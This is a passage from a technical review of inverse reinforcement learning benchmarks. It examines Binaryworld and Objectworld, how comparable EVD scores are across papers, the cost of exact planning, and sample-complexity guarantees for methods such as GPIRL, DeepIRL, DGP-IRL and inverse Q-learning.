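GPIRL's kernel assumes that cells with similar features have similar rewards. Jin, Damianou and colleagues (2015), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Deep Gaussian Process*, point out that Binaryworld breaks this assumption in both directions, because patterns close together can have opposite rewards and patterns far apart can have the same one. Starting from any pattern with four blue cells, the rewards of the patterns around it are as follows:

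| Cells changed | Patterns with reward 1 | Reward 0 | Reward −1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 4 | 5 |
| 2 | 20 | 16 | 0 |
| 3 | 0 | 44 | 40 |
| 4 | 60 | 66 | 0 |

None of the nine most similar patterns has the same reward, and more than half have the opposite reward. The average reward changes sign with each additional cell that differs, but the kernel's correlation is always positive and only shrinks as more cells differ.

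Suppose GPIRL gives each feature a relevance of 4, so that patterns differing in one cell have a correlation of exp(−2), or 0.14. A pattern with four blue cells has a true reward of 1. Given the exact rewards of the nine patterns that differ from it in one cell, GPIRL would predict a reward of −0.59. Given the exact rewards of all 511 other patterns, it would predict −1.17, which is even worse, because a Gaussian process fits the smoothest reward that matches the data.

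GPIRL could ignore Objectworld's distractors by setting their relevance to zero. In Binaryworld, if GPIRL ignored any one cell, it could not tell some patterns with a reward of 1 from patterns with a reward of −1. Raising the relevance of all nine features reduces the false inferences, but GPIRL then has to memorise each pattern separately and predicts a reward near 0 for any pattern it hasn't seen.

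Memorising can work on the board where the demonstrations took place. A 32 by 32 board has 1,024 cells, so each pattern appears twice on average, but about one pattern in seven doesn't appear at all. The demonstrator also won't visit every cell. A new board will therefore contain patterns for which the learner has no evidence.

### Conjunctions and networks

FIRL and Choi and Kim's BNP-FIRL have a different problem because they join simple features with "and". A conjunction that leaves any of the nine cells unspecified covers pairs of patterns that differ only in that cell. If one pattern in a pair has a reward of 1, the other has a reward of 0 or −1. FIRL's regression tree puts each pattern in exactly one leaf, so every pattern with a reward of 1 or −1 needs its own leaf.

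BNP-FIRL can add up overlapping conjunctions, but Binaryworld has no short list of them like the four it found in Objectworld. Wulfmeier and colleagues put the number required at 2⁹, one for each pattern. That is somewhat too high, because patterns with a reward of zero don't need a conjunction, so 252 are enough. That is still a very large number to learn from a few hundred or a thousand demonstrated actions.

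A neural network can express the rule much more briefly. Four of the rectified linear units that DeepIRL uses are sufficient:

r = max(0, n − 3) − 3 max(0, n − 4) + 3 max(0, n − 5) − max(0, n − 6)

With four blue cells, only the first term is active and the reward is 1. With five, the sum is 2 − 3 = −1, and with six it is 3 − 6 + 3 = 0. Each unit adds up the nine features with equal weights to get n, so the same few parameters apply to all 512 patterns. Once the network has learned them, it gives the right reward even for patterns absent from the training data.

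*Neuroevolution-Based Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016) argues that neural networks are generally better than kernels at generalising beyond nearby examples when a function is highly uneven. But the formula shows only that a suitable network exists, so experiments are needed to test whether training finds it from demonstrations.

### The first comparison

Wulfmeier and colleagues ran DeepIRL, GPIRL, linear MaxEnt and BNP-FIRL (which they call NPB-FIRL) on Binaryworld, again using demonstrations with 30% random actions. They scored the learned rewards by EVD on the training board and on new boards.

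DeepIRL did best. GPIRL needed more demonstrations to perform well, because it had to estimate the rewards of the different patterns separately. BNP-FIRL scored poorly, although it had matched GPIRL on Objectworld in Choi and Kim's tests. The paper plots the scores as curves but doesn't give the numbers in the text.

Maps of the rewards learned from 128 demonstrations fit the explanation above. GPIRL recovered the correct reward for some of the patterns it had encountered but was inaccurate on the others, and its map was too smooth. DeepIRL's map was close to the true one.

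The same group designed both DeepIRL and Binaryworld. This matters because the reward depends on a sum of features followed by a few sharp bends, and a small network with rectified linear units expresses such functions well. On Objectworld, GPIRL needed fewer demonstrations than DeepIRL. Together, the two results suggest that the better method depends on the structure of the reward, but neither board shows which structure is more common in practice.

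### Learning the coordinates in which similarity works

GPIRL would have little trouble with Binaryworld if the only feature were the number of blue cells. The reward function would then have only ten possible inputs, 0 to 9, and all patterns with four blue cells would give it the same input. Jin and colleagues developed a method designed to learn such a feature.

DGP-IRL is a deep Gaussian process that stacks two Gaussian processes. The first turns the supplied features of each cell into new coordinates, called latent because the learner never observes them. The second computes the reward from these coordinates, on the assumption that cells close together in the new space have similar rewards. The MaxEnt model of the demonstrator then uses this reward, as in GPIRL. Training adjusts both layers together, so the demonstrated actions influence the coordinates as well as the reward.

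The probability of the demonstrations under this model involves an integral over all possible latent coordinates, which has no exact solution, so Jin and colleagues maximise a computable lower bound on the probability. The bound includes a penalty for moving the first layer far from its prior, which discourages overfitting. To limit the computation, each layer summarises the data with K inducing points. For n cells, the amount of computation then grows with nK² instead of n³. On a new board, the learner computes each cell's latent coordinates and then uses them to predict the reward.

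In the Binaryworld test, the linear methods (MaxEnt and two margin-based methods, MMP and LEARCH) did badly. GPIRL and DGP-IRL both reached a satisfactory EVD on the training board, but GPIRL fell clearly behind DGP-IRL on new boards, as one would expect from a learner that has memorised many patterns without finding the rule.

Jin and colleagues also plotted the patterns along two of the latent coordinates. Patterns with different rewards were mixed together in the original features but formed separate clusters in the latent space. Jin and colleagues conclude that DGP-IRL had uncovered how the reward was generated. The low EVD on new boards supports this conclusion better than the clusters do, since a method could also separate the patterns it was trained on by memorising them.

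DGP-IRL also did better than GPIRL on the simulated highway and on both training and new boards in Objectworld. The kernel's assumption is much closer to the truth in Objectworld than in Binaryworld. Jin and colleagues note that Objectworld's rewards form separate clusters when one plots the two relevant distances against each other. But GPIRL's learned rewards were still noisy in their Objectworld test with continuous features.

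Jin and colleagues favor Gaussian processes over neural networks because, they argue, most deep models need very large amounts of data, which demonstrators can rarely provide. DeepIRL's results with few demonstrations on Objectworld make this plausible. But they didn't compare their method with DeepIRL, so their results don't show which one learns Binaryworld's rule from fewer demonstrations.

### Several demonstrators with different rewards

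*Deep Adaptive Multi-Intention Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Bighashdel, Meletis and colleagues, 2021) later made Binaryworld harder by mixing demonstrators with different goals. It kept the three cases of four blue cells, five blue cells and everything else, but assigned them the values 5, −10 and 0 in all six possible orders, which gives six reward functions. The learner sees eight-step paths without being told which reward function produced each path or how many reward functions there are.

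The method uses a neural network with hidden layers shared by all demonstrators and a separate linear output for each reward. During training, it assigns each path to an existing reward or creates a new one. The main test used six random boards, and each demonstrator had one of three rewards. Two versions of the method had a much lower average EVD than two earlier methods for mixed demonstrators, on both the original boards and new ones.

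Both earlier methods use linear rewards, so this gap is weak evidence of how well the new method separates the demonstrators. The best linear functions of the nine features explain only 5.2%, 1.8% and 0.4% of the variance in the three test rewards, so the linear methods could have learned very little of these rewards even if they had sorted the paths perfectly.

In another experiment, Bighashdel and colleagues compared their method with versions of itself that always assumed two rewards or always assumed five, while the true number varied from one to six. These versions did worse when the number they assumed was wrong. All of them used the same kind of network, so the difference can't come from linearity.

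### What a good score is evidence for

Binaryworld tests how well a reward model represents interactions between many features and extends them to new combinations, with most other difficulties absent. The learner is given the effects of its actions. It also receives the nine colours directly as features, so it doesn't have to recognise anything in an image or select which cells to use. About a quarter of the cells carry the bonus, so one is usually nearby and good behaviour requires little long-range planning. In a separate test, however, Wulfmeier and colleagues gave the network only each cell's own colour.

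A method can therefore do well on Binaryworld and still fail on a task with a distant goal or poor features. A low score shows that the method can't learn this kind of interaction from the available demonstrations, but it can still do well on other tasks, because many practical rewards may not contain such an interaction. Few people have preferences that reverse when a count goes from four to five and disappear at six, as Binaryworld's reward does.

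Binaryworld appears to be rarely used in recent work, even where it would be a natural test. Rusu and colleagues did not use it in 2026, although they present their hyperbolic method as a way to study combinations of features. On the museum paths, they compared the method with DeepIRL and measured how features interact. To measure this, they varied two features of a learned reward while holding the others fixed, fitted the best additive reward to the result, and examined what was left over.

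Only the hyperbolic rewards left a visible remainder. DeepIRL's learned reward was close to additive, although its network had 1,601 parameters and such networks had learned complicated interactions in Binaryworld. With 18 training paths, it may have had too little data to find any. Because the true reward is unknown, the comparison can't show whether DeepIRL missed real interactions.

Binaryworld could test such claims against a known answer, and it would probably be a hard test for the hyperbolic method. That method learns one number per feature, and all nine numbers would have to be equal for every pattern with four blue cells to receive the same reward. The learned reward would then depend only on the number of blue cells and could change direction at most once as that number rises, whereas Binaryworld's reward rises, falls and rises again. The pairwise measure would also need care, because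 the interaction between two cells is −3 when three of the other seven are blue and +3 when four are, and it averages zero over all the patterns.

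## Can Objectworld scores be compared between papers?

Objectworld scores usually can't be compared between papers. Since Levine and colleagues introduced Objectworld in 2011, researchers have used the name for boards that differ in size, density, features and the rule that sets the reward. They also compute the expected value difference (EVD) in different ways.

Three later papers used Objectworld to test different methods. *CWAE-IRL* (Kusari, 2019) trained a neural network to reconstruct the agent's next state from its current state, its action and an estimated reward. *Stochastic Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ju, 2019) estimated a probability distribution over reward weights rather than a single set. *Deep Inverse Q-learning with Constraints* (Kalweit et al., 2020) calculated the reward from the demonstrator's action probabilities, without solving the MDP again after each adjustment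 to the reward.

### Eight boards with one name

In the table below, a dash means that the description of the experiment omits that setting. C is the number of colours and N is the width of the board.

| Paper | Grid | Actions | Objects | Features | Distances for the bonus |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Levine and colleagues | 32 × 32 | 5 | — | 2C distances or 2CN thresholds | 3 and 2 cells |
| Wulfmeier and colleagues | 32 × 32 | 5 | — | C distances or CN thresholds | 3 and 2 cells |
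| Jin and colleagues | — | 5 | — | one distance per colour group | 3 and 1 steps |
| Kusari | 10 × 10 | 5 | — | 4 distances | 3 and 2 cells |
| Ju | 10 × 10 | 5 | 25 | 2C distances or 2CN thresholds | 3 and 2 steps |
| Kalweit and colleagues | 32 × 32 | 5 | 50 | 2C distances | — |
| *Nonparametric Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Data-Parallel Gibbs Sampling* | 10 × 10 | 4 | 5 | 16 colour indicators | none (linear reward) |
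| Rusu and colleagues | 32 × 32 | — | 8 to 50 | 2C distances | 3 and 2 cells |

Some of these differences change what the test measures. On an original board with two colours, two of the four distances are distractors. Wulfmeier and colleagues describe only one distance per colour, so in their main comparison, which uses two colours, the learner would receive only the two distances that determine the reward.

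Jin and colleagues shortened one of the two distances from 2 to 1, which makes bonus cells rarer. If distance is counted in moves, only five cells are close enough to an object of the second colour, compared with a three by three block of nine in the original.

The number of objects matters even more. The following shares assume two colours, random placement and the original distances:

| Board | Bonus cells | Penalty cells | Cells near colour 2 that carry the bonus |
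|---|---|---|---|
| 32 × 32, 8 objects | 0.3% | 8% | 8% |
| 32 × 32, 50 objects | 8% | 35% | 43% |
| 10 × 10, 25 objects | 56% | 34% | 90% |

On a board as crowded as Ju's, nearly all cells near colour 2 are also near colour 1, so a learner that rewards closeness to colour 2, as a linear method may, is right nine times out of ten. With 8 objects on a large board, the same learner is almost always wrong. The reward is nonlinear on all three boards, but the nonlinearity has much less effect on the crowded one.

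### Different demonstrations and different scores

| Paper | Demonstrated paths | Score | Repeats |
|---|---|---|---|
| Levine and colleagues | 4 to 128, of 8 steps | EVD, best actions | 8 |
| Wulfmeier and colleagues | varied, 30% random actions | EVD, best actions | several |
| Jin and colleagues | varied | EVD | several |
| Kusari | 16 steps each | maps of the reward | — |
| Ju | 20, of 50 steps | EVD | — |
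| Kalweit and colleagues | up to 512, of 8 steps | EVD, probabilistic policies | 5 |
| *Nonparametric Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Data-Parallel Gibbs Sampling* | 20 or 30, of 20 steps | grouping of paths, error in weights | — |
| Rusu and colleagues | varied | EVD, both kinds of policy | 16 |

The amount of demonstration data differs greatly between papers. Ju's 20 paths contain 1,000 actions on a board of 100 cells, or ten actions per cell. The 16 paths that GPIRL needed in 2011 contain one action for every eight cells. In another experiment, Ju describes fewer than 200 demonstrations as very few.

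Kusari compared pictures of the learned rewards with a picture of the true rewards, and didn't compute an EVD. The new method captured the scale of the rewards best, which Kusari attributes to a prior that keeps the rewards close to a normal distribution. But that distribution has a standard deviation of 1 and the true rewards run from −1 to 1, so the prior favours the right scale whatever the demonstrations contain. EVD for the best actions would not have shown this advantage, because it doesn't depend on the scale of the learned rewards.

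### Why EVD has no common scale

The most that an agent can lose at each time step is the difference between the highest and the lowest reward. EVD therefore can't exceed

(r_max − r_min) / (1 − γ)

For rewards of 1 and −1, the largest possible loss is 20 with a discount factor of 0.9, 40 with 0.95 and 200 with 0.99. A score of 10 is therefore half of the largest possible loss with a discount factor of 0.9, but a twentieth of it with 0.99.

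The 2011 paper gives neither the size of the rewards nor the discount factor. The EVD axes of its plots run to 30, but this doesn't prove that the limit was above 20, because an axis can extend beyond the data. If the discount factor was 0.9, a score of 30 would require the highest and lowest rewards to differ by at least 3, as Choi and Kim's later values of 1 and −2 do. To compare new results with the 2011 curves, a reader has to find the original settings in the software that Levine and colleagues released.

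Scores may not be comparable even when a paper gives all its settings. Ju used rewards of 1, −1 and 0 and a discount factor of 0.9, so the average EVD cannot exceed 20. Three of the four reported EVDs are above this limit: 48.9 for MaxEnt, 31.1 for its neural network version, and 33.7 for the linear version of the new method. The neural version of the new method has an EVD of 11.3.

The figures may be the sum of the losses from all 100 starting cells, in which case MaxEnt loses about 0.49 per cell, which is small. They may instead be the length of the vector of 100 losses, in which case a typical loss is about 4.9. Neither matches the usual definition of EVD as an average.

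The choice of policy also affects the score. Unlike Levine and colleagues, Kalweit and colleagues used probabilistic policies for both the true and the learned reward, because their method assumes a demonstrator who chooses actions that way. The row of three cells from the section on EVD shows how much this matters. The true reward is 0, 0 and 1, and the agent is equally likely to start in any cell. The last two columns use MaxEnt policies for the learned reward, but compare them with different baselines:

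| Learned reward | Best actions | MaxEnt policy, compared with the demonstrator | MaxEnt policy, compared with the best policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0, 1 | 0 | 0 | 1.5 |
| 0, 0, 10 | 0 | −1.5 | 0 |
| 0, 0, 0.01 | 0 | 4.1 | 5.7 |

All three rewards lead to the same best actions. If the demonstrator is the baseline, a learner whose reward is ten times too large gets a negative score, because it acts more consistently than the demonstrator and collects more true reward. If the best policy is the baseline, the same learner scores better than one that found the exact true reward. A low score under probabilistic policies can therefore reflect the scale of the learned reward as much as its shape.

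Researchers could make scores easier to interpret by also reporting the loss of an agent that moves at random. On the row of three cells, such an agent has an average value of 3.33, compared with 9.03 for the best policy, so it loses 5.7. An EVD of 2.7 is just under half of that loss. Dividing by the random agent's loss removes the effect of the reward's units, but ratios from crowded and sparse boards still aren't comparable.

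### An Objectworld with linear rewards

*Nonparametric Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Data-Parallel Gibbs Sampling*, from July 2026, departs furthest from the original. Its learner receives a mixture of paths from experts with different preferences and must infer how many kinds of expert there are, which paths come from the same kind, and what each kind prefers.

The board has 10 by 10 cells and five objects, and the agent has four actions because it can't choose to stay put. The 16 indicator features record the colours of the nearest and second-nearest objects, with eight possible colours for each. Every expert's reward is a weighted sum of these features, so this version lacks the main difficulty of the original Objectworld.

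The method starts with a guess about the groups and revises it in repeated sweeps, a procedure known as Gibbs sampling. In each sweep it reconsiders every path and assigns it at random, with probabilities in the proportions

existing group k: n_k · P(path | w_k)

new group: α · P(path | w_new)

where n_k is the number of other paths in the group, w_k holds the group's reward weights, and w_new is a fresh random draw of weights. The constant α, set to 5 in the main tests, controls how readily the method opens new groups. The method then proposes a small random change to each group's weights and tends to keep changes that make the group's paths more probable.

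In the main test, ten paths came from an expert who likes red and dislikes blue, and ten from an expert with the opposite preferences. After 500 sweeps, the method had sorted all 20 paths correctly, for an adjusted Rand index of 1 (a random grouping scores about 0). MaxEnt scored 0 only because it fits one reward to all the paths and so puts them in a single group. Any method that learns a single reward would get the same score, however flexible its reward model.

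The perfect result is also fragile. With the same settings but only 300 sweeps, a run in the paper's sensitivity test produced three groups and an index of 0.458.

The recovered weights look much worse than the grouping. After rescaling to length 1, they were on average 1.355 away from the true weights, which corresponds to a cosine similarity of about 0.08. Two unrelated vectors of length 1 are typically 1.414 apart. MaxEnt's single reward came slightly closer, at 1.194. The paper also reports accurate weights for red and blue and weights near zero for everything else, which is hard to reconcile with such a large distance.

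Part of the error may be harmless. Five objects can show at most five of the eight colours, so at least six of the 16 indicators are zero in every cell, and the paths contain no information about those indicators' weights. The study doesn't report an EVD, which would have shown whether the errors affect behaviour.

The default board also has no blue objects, so the expert who likes blue can only avoid red. The correct grouping therefore shows only that the method can separate an expert who seeks red from one who avoids it, which is about the easiest contrast possible.

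The problem appeared when the experimenters added a third expert, who likes black and dislikes green. The index fell to 0.58, and changing α didn't help. They then generated 20 more boards and found only one with red, blue and black objects. On that board the index was 0.48. The method briefly found three groups but kept merging the expert who likes blue with the one who likes black, because their paths overlapped too much.

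The shortage of suitable boards was predictable, because five objects that each take one of eight colours at random include all three required colours only 8% of the time. Making this 95% likely would take about 31 objects. The study recommends placing objects deliberately or using a larger grid, and concludes that experimenters must check on the actual board whether different rewards lead to different behaviour.

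The study also split the work among several processors. Eight ran 4.8 times as fast as one, but the index fell from 0.80 to 0.14. Each processor adjusted its own copy of the weights, and the program then treated slightly different copies of one group as separate groups. This finding is about the software and has no bearing on which reward models can learn Objectworld's original rule.

### New worlds and the methods published with them

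GPIRL did best on Objectworld in the paper that introduced both, and the same is true of DeepIRL and Binaryworld. An innocent explanation is that researchers notice a weakness in existing methods, build a world that exposes it, as Levine and colleagues acknowledged doing, and then show that their own method doesn't share it.

A world built this way can show that a weakness exists, because one clear failure is enough, but it can't show how often the weakness matters elsewhere. Researchers may also put more effort into tuning their own method than the methods they compare it with. Kusari ran a public implementation of the older neural network method without modifying it. Ju's neural version of MaxEnt used sigmoid units, while Wulfmeier and colleagues had used rectified linear ones, so a poor score for one network may be weak evidence about the other.

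Wulfmeier and colleagues found that GPIRL needed fewer demonstrations than their own DeepIRL on Objectworld. This supports the 2011 result, and it is more convincing because it goes against the researchers' own interest. Jin and colleagues confirmed that GPIRL has trouble with new boards in Binaryworld, but they too were promoting a rival method, and they didn't test DeepIRL.

An independent comparison would need experimenters who are not testing a method of their own and who fix the boards and the scoring rule before seeing any results. They would give every method the same demonstrations and the same amount of tuning. The boards would need to include both linear and nonlinear rewards, and both sparse and crowded layouts, since each of these choices can favour a different method. The experimenters would also need to publish the rewards, the discount factor and the score of a random agent.

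### What a single paper can still show

Within one paper, most of these problems affect every method equally. If the methods learn from the same paths and are tested on the same boards, multiplying the true rewards by a positive number multiplies every EVD by that number, so the ranking of a given set of learned rewards stays the same. The comparison is also fair when every method uses the same discount factor, but a different discount factor could reverse the ranking, because it changes which policies are optimal for the learned rewards and how much later losses count. The ranking of the four methods in Ju's experiment may still be right for the discount factor used there, even though the numbers exceed the possible range. But it comes from one displayed example, so it is weaker evidence than an average over many boards.

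Comparisons that change only one thing are the most informative. Levine and colleagues added colours while keeping the rule and the number of paths fixed, so the change in each method's score measured its sensitivity to distractors. Wulfmeier and colleagues used the same model of the demonstrator for MaxEnt and DeepIRL, so the gap between them is good evidence that a nonlinear reward helps. Rusu and colleagues scored the same learned rewards under both kinds of policy, and their hyperbolic method did best under both, so the choice of policy is unlikely to explain its lead.

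## Which results depend on a small world that can be solved exactly?

In the Objectworld and Binaryworld experiments, a computer could solve every board exactly and the learner knew the transition probabilities. These conditions make the results easier to interpret, but they remove difficulties a learner would face in a larger world. The boards have hardly grown since 2011, and Rusu and colleagues still used boards of 32 by 32 cells in 2026.

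### What an exact solution makes possible

On a 32 by 32 board, a computer can find the optimal policy and its value to numerical precision. The MaxEnt update, which compares observed with expected visits, can also be exact. The expected visits d satisfy

d(s′) = p₀(s′) + γ Σ d(s) P(a|s) P(s′|s,a)

where p₀(s′) is the probability of starting in s′ and the sum runs over all states s and actions a. These are 1,024 linear equations with 1,024 unknowns.

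A learner that can't solve these equations has to simulate paths and count the visits. If 1% of the simulated paths visit a certain cell, 100 paths give an estimate with a standard error of one percentage point, which is as large as the quantity being estimated. With 10,000 paths, the standard error is still a tenth of that quantity, and this error enters every update.

An exact solver rules out planning errors, so a bad score must come from the reward model, the demonstrator model, the data, or the search for the best-fitting reward. Experimenters can check these separately. For example, they can fit the reward model directly to the table of true rewards to see whether it can represent them, or replace the sampled paths with the demonstrator's exact action probabilities.

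### The cost of planning after every update

Most of the IRL methods tested on these boards re-solve the MDP after each change to the reward. On the standard board, with five actions and at most five outcomes for each, one sweep of value iteration requires 1,024 × 5 × 5 = 25,600 multiplications. A program that stores the full transition table, zeros included, needs about 5.2 million.

Each sweep multiplies the remaining error by the discount factor at worst. Reducing the error to a millionth of its original size takes 132 sweeps with a discount factor of 0.9 and 1,375 with 0.99. The table shows the work for one complete plan with a discount factor of 0.99 if the program skips the zeros:

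| World | States | Multiplications |
|---|---|---|
| 32 by 32 board | 1,024 | 35 million |
| The same board, with an agent that faces one of four directions | 4,096 | 141 million |
| The same board, with ten switches that are on or off | 1,048,576 | 36 billion |
| Lunar Lander, with each continuous quantity divided into 20 levels | 256 million | 1.4 trillion |

Lunar Lander simulates a spacecraft landing. Its state has six continuous quantities, such as height and speed, and two indicators for whether the legs touch the ground. The Lunar Lander estimate assumes that each of the four actions has a single outcome.

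Each new variable multiplies the number of states by the number of values it can take. At a billion multiplications per second, an IRL run with 1,000 updates would take 35 seconds on the plain board, ten hours with the switches and 16 days on this coarse version of Lunar Lander.

The number of demonstrations needed doesn't have to grow at the same rate. Abbeel and Ng's grid had 16,384 cells but only 64 unknown weights, so a few demonstrated paths were enough, though the planner still had to visit every cell.

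### Solving the problem only once

Kalweit and colleagues avoided repeated planning in their 2020 experiments on Objectworld. Their exact method, Inverse Action-value Iteration, assumes that the demonstrator takes each action with probability proportional to exp Q*(s,a), where Q* is the value of taking the action and behaving optimally afterwards. The action probabilities then give the differences between action values directly:

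Q*(s,a) − Q*(s,b) = log P(a|s) − log P(b|s)

Suppose the demonstrator's last decision is between two actions, and it chooses one of them 73% of the time. The logarithms of the two probabilities differ by about 1, so the reward for that action is about 1 higher than for the other. For earlier decisions, the method compares the actions after reducing each one's log-probability by the discounted value of what follows that action. In a world where every path ends and no state repeats, it can work backwards from the end and calculate each state's rewards once. On Objectworld, which has no end, it repeats the calculation until the rewards stop changing.

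Their sampled method, Inverse Q-learning, needs neither the transition table nor the exact action probabilities. It counts how often the demonstrator takes each action and updates its estimates after every observed move.

Kalweit and colleagues gave the methods 1.7 million moves on a 32 by 32 board, or about 1,660 per cell. The frequencies of the actions matched the demonstrator's true probabilities, so lack of data was hardly a limit. These are the averages over five runs:

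| Method | Uses the transition table | EVD | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inverse Action-value Iteration | yes | 0.09 | 1.77 minutes |
| Inverse Q-learning | no | 1.47 | 21.06 minutes |
| MaxEnt | yes | 11.58 | 8.08 hours |
| MaxEnt with one planning sweep per update | yes | 4.33 | 12.2 hours |

The two new methods share the same assumptions, so the difference between them is a fair indication of how much the transition table helps. The method without the table took 12 times as long to learn and ended with a higher EVD, despite the huge amount of data.

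The gap between the new methods and MaxEnt is harder to interpret because they used different kinds of reward. MaxEnt used a linear reward, which can't express Objectworld's rule, while the new methods learned a separate reward for each of the 5,120 combinations of cell and action. But the linear reward doesn't explain all of MaxEnt's loss, because the version with one sweep per update also used one and lost much less.

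The running times also depend on how the program is written. In 8.08 hours, a computer that performs a billion multiplications per second could complete about 4,000 plans with the full transition table, or more than 800,000 if it skipped the zeros. Planning only once does save time, but the amount saved on this board may depend largely on the implementation.

The exact method may not have found the true reward either, even with an EVD of 0.09. Kalweit and colleagues' proof shows that the equations for a state with n actions have rank n − 1, so one number per state remains undetermined, as in Cao and colleagues' formula, although Kalweit and colleagues write that the method can recover the true reward if the observed actions follow the assumed probabilities. The resulting table of rewards also applies to only one board.

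### Learning without known transitions

Some methods worked without a transition table before inverse Q-learning. According to Kalweit and colleagues' comparison, Relative Entropy IRL, from 2011, needs no model of the environment but assumes a linear reward. Guided Cost Learning, which Chelsea Finn, Sergey Levine and Pieter Abbeel published in 2016, handles unknown transitions together with continuous states and nonlinear rewards. It still requires repeated planning, in an inner loop that improves a policy by sampling.

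A learner can also estimate the transitions and then plan with the estimates. Errors in them then become errors in the reward. If P̂ is the estimated table, a method that computes the reward from action values, as Inverse Action-value Iteration does, makes an error of

γ Σ (P(s′|s,a) − P̂(s′|s,a)) V(s′)

With rewards between −1 and 1 and a discount factor of 0.9, values range from −10 to 10. If the learner moves five percentage points of probability from the worst state to the best one, the error in the reward is 0.9 × 0.05 × 20 = 0.9, almost as large as the largest true reward. On a grid, an action can reach only neighbouring cells, which usually have similar values, so the typical error is smaller.

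Estimating a 70% chance of success with a standard error of five percentage points takes 84 attempts. Doing this separately for every action in every cell of a 32 by 32 board takes about 430,000 moves. If the agent slips at the same rate everywhere, a learner could pool its observations and would need far fewer moves, but somebody would again have to supply that fact about the world.

### How far ahead should the learner plan?

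Small boards take little compute to solve, so experimenters can also vary the planner. Xu, Doshi-Velez and Hsu (2025), in *On the Effective Horizon of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, studied which discount factor a learner should use if the demonstrator's is 0.99. They tested Ng and Russell's linear program and MaxEnt on a 10 by 10 gridworld with four goals, a 15 by 15 gridworld with six, and two versions of Objectworld, one with a linear reward and one with a nonlinear one.

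Both methods matched the expert's actions in the most cells when they used a discount factor below 0.99, on all four tasks and with every amount of data. A likely reason is that a learner that looks far ahead can explain one observed step by a reward almost anywhere on the board. With few demonstrations, many of these explanations are wrong. A shorter horizon rules out those that rely on the most distant rewards, but if it is too short, the learner can no longer connect a step with the goal it leads to.

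Xu and colleagues express this trade-off as a limit on the value lost:

2R/(1 − γ̂)² · √(log(|S||Π|/2δ)/2N) + R(γ₀ − γ̂)/((1 − γ₀)(1 − γ̂))

Here R is the largest reward, γ₀ is the true discount factor, γ̂ is the learner's, N is the number of observed actions, |S| is the number of states and |Π| is the number of policies that could be optimal with γ̂. The limit holds with probability 1 − δ. The left term shrinks with more data and grows with γ̂, while the right term falls to zero as γ̂ approaches γ₀.

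The formula gives the direction of each effect but not a useful estimate of its size. With R = 1 and discount factors of 0.99 and 0.9, the right term alone is 90, and no policy can lose more than 100. In arguing that |Π| grows with the discount factor, Xu and colleagues state that only one policy can be optimal when γ̂ is 0. This is true only if we fix the best immediate action in each state beforehand. If rewards may depend freely on the action, every policy is optimal for some reward even when γ̂ is 0.

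The experiments are therefore the better evidence. They also test a practical way to choose the discount factor, in which the learner sets aside a fifth of the demonstrated actions, learns a reward with each of 20 discount factors, and keeps the one that best predicts the actions it set aside. This worked almost as well as choosing it with the expert's action known in every cell. But Xu and colleagues counted the cells with a wrong action instead of computing EVD, so a harmless mistake counted as much as a serious one. It remains unclear how much true value a shorter horizon saves.

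### Demonstrations that cover the board

In Xu and colleagues' tests, the linear program made few errors when it had plenty of data, even with a very short horizon. It could match the expert cell by cell, with little need to infer where the expert was going. Data that covers much of the world can therefore hide a learner's inability to generalize to places it hasn't seen.

The 128 paths in the 2011 Objectworld experiment contain an average of one observed action per cell. If the steps fell on random cells, they would reach 63% of the board. Real paths overlap more and so reach fewer cells, but on a 320 by 320 board the same number of steps could reach at most 1% of the cells. Smaller boards often have even better coverage. In *Nonparametric Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Data-Parallel Gibbs Sampling*, the 20 paths of 20 steps contain an average of four actions per cell.

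How much the demonstrations' coverage of the cells matters depends on how the method represents the reward. Kalweit and colleagues' methods learn each cell separately, and they outperformed both linear MaxEnt and DeepIRL only with more than 256 eight-step paths, an average of two actions per cell. DeepIRL did well with 8 to 256 paths because its network applies what it learns in one cell to cells with similar features. Its results became worse and more variable with 512 paths, so more coverage doesn't guarantee a better learned reward.

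GPIRL needed only 16 paths in 2011, so coverage can't explain its success either. A method that uses features depends mainly on whether the demonstrations include the relevant combinations of features. Objectworld has only four of these, and a larger board drawn under the same rule would have the same four.

### What the guarantees for small worlds cover

Zhao, Wang and Bai (2024), in *Is Inverse Reinforcement Learning Harder than Standard Reinforcement Learning?*, calculated how many demonstrations are enough in a finite world with unknown transitions. Their learner tries to recover the whole set of rewards that make the expert's policy optimal. If the data consist of complete expert paths of H steps in a world with S states, the number of paths required grows as

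H³ · S · log N / ε²

apart from constants and smaller terms. The permitted error in value is ε, and log N measures the variety of value functions that the learner has to consider. Without further restrictions, log N can be about as large as S, so doubling the width of a board multiplies the requirement by 16.

For paths of eight steps on 1,024 cells and an ε of 1, the formula gives more than 500 million paths, compared with at most 128 in the 2011 experiment. The formula is consistent with the experiments because the guarantee covers the worst case, in which every state, action and time step may have its own reward. Describing the reward by features could make log N much smaller if it also narrows the range of possible value functions.

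Zhao and colleagues also prove a lower bound on the amount of data needed, but it grows with S times the smaller of S and the number of actions. A grid has many more cells than actions, so it is still open whether a learner needs data in proportion to S² there.

With expert paths alone, the guarantee covers errors only over the states that the expert tends to visit. The rarer another policy's states and actions are in the demonstrations, the more data the learner needs to extend the guarantee to that policy. If any of those states or actions never appears, the guarantee fails.

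A small error in this sense isn't enough for safe planning, because an agent could head for a state outside the data whose reward the learner has overestimated. Zhao and colleagues therefore subtract a penalty from the learned reward that is larger where there are fewer observations. With high probability, the learned reward then never exceeds the corresponding true reward, and they can bound the loss from planning with it. They extend the guarantees to a different world if it is similar enough to the original. Experimenters usually meet this condition by design when they generate new boards under the same rules.

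### From an 8 by 8 board to Atari games

Bajgar, Tisnikar and colleagues (2026), in *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, took one method, QVIRL, from small gridworlds to much larger tasks. QVIRL learns a probability distribution over the optimal action values and derives the rewards from it:

R(s,a) = Q*(s,a) − γ Σ P(s′|s,a) max over a′ of Q*(s′,a′)

Computing rewards from action values takes one step, while computing action values from rewards requires solving the MDP. QVIRL therefore avoids the planning loop, like Kalweit and colleagues' methods, but it also estimates how uncertain each reward is.

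The small worlds were 100 random boards of 8 by 8 cells, each cell with its own random reward. Such a reward is linear if every cell has its own indicator feature. The learner received five paths of at most five steps, which left at least 39 of the 64 cells unvisited. It was given the transitions and could compute the sum in the formula exactly. The boards were small enough for ValueWalk, a slow sampling method, to draw 5,000 rewards from the correct distribution for comparison.

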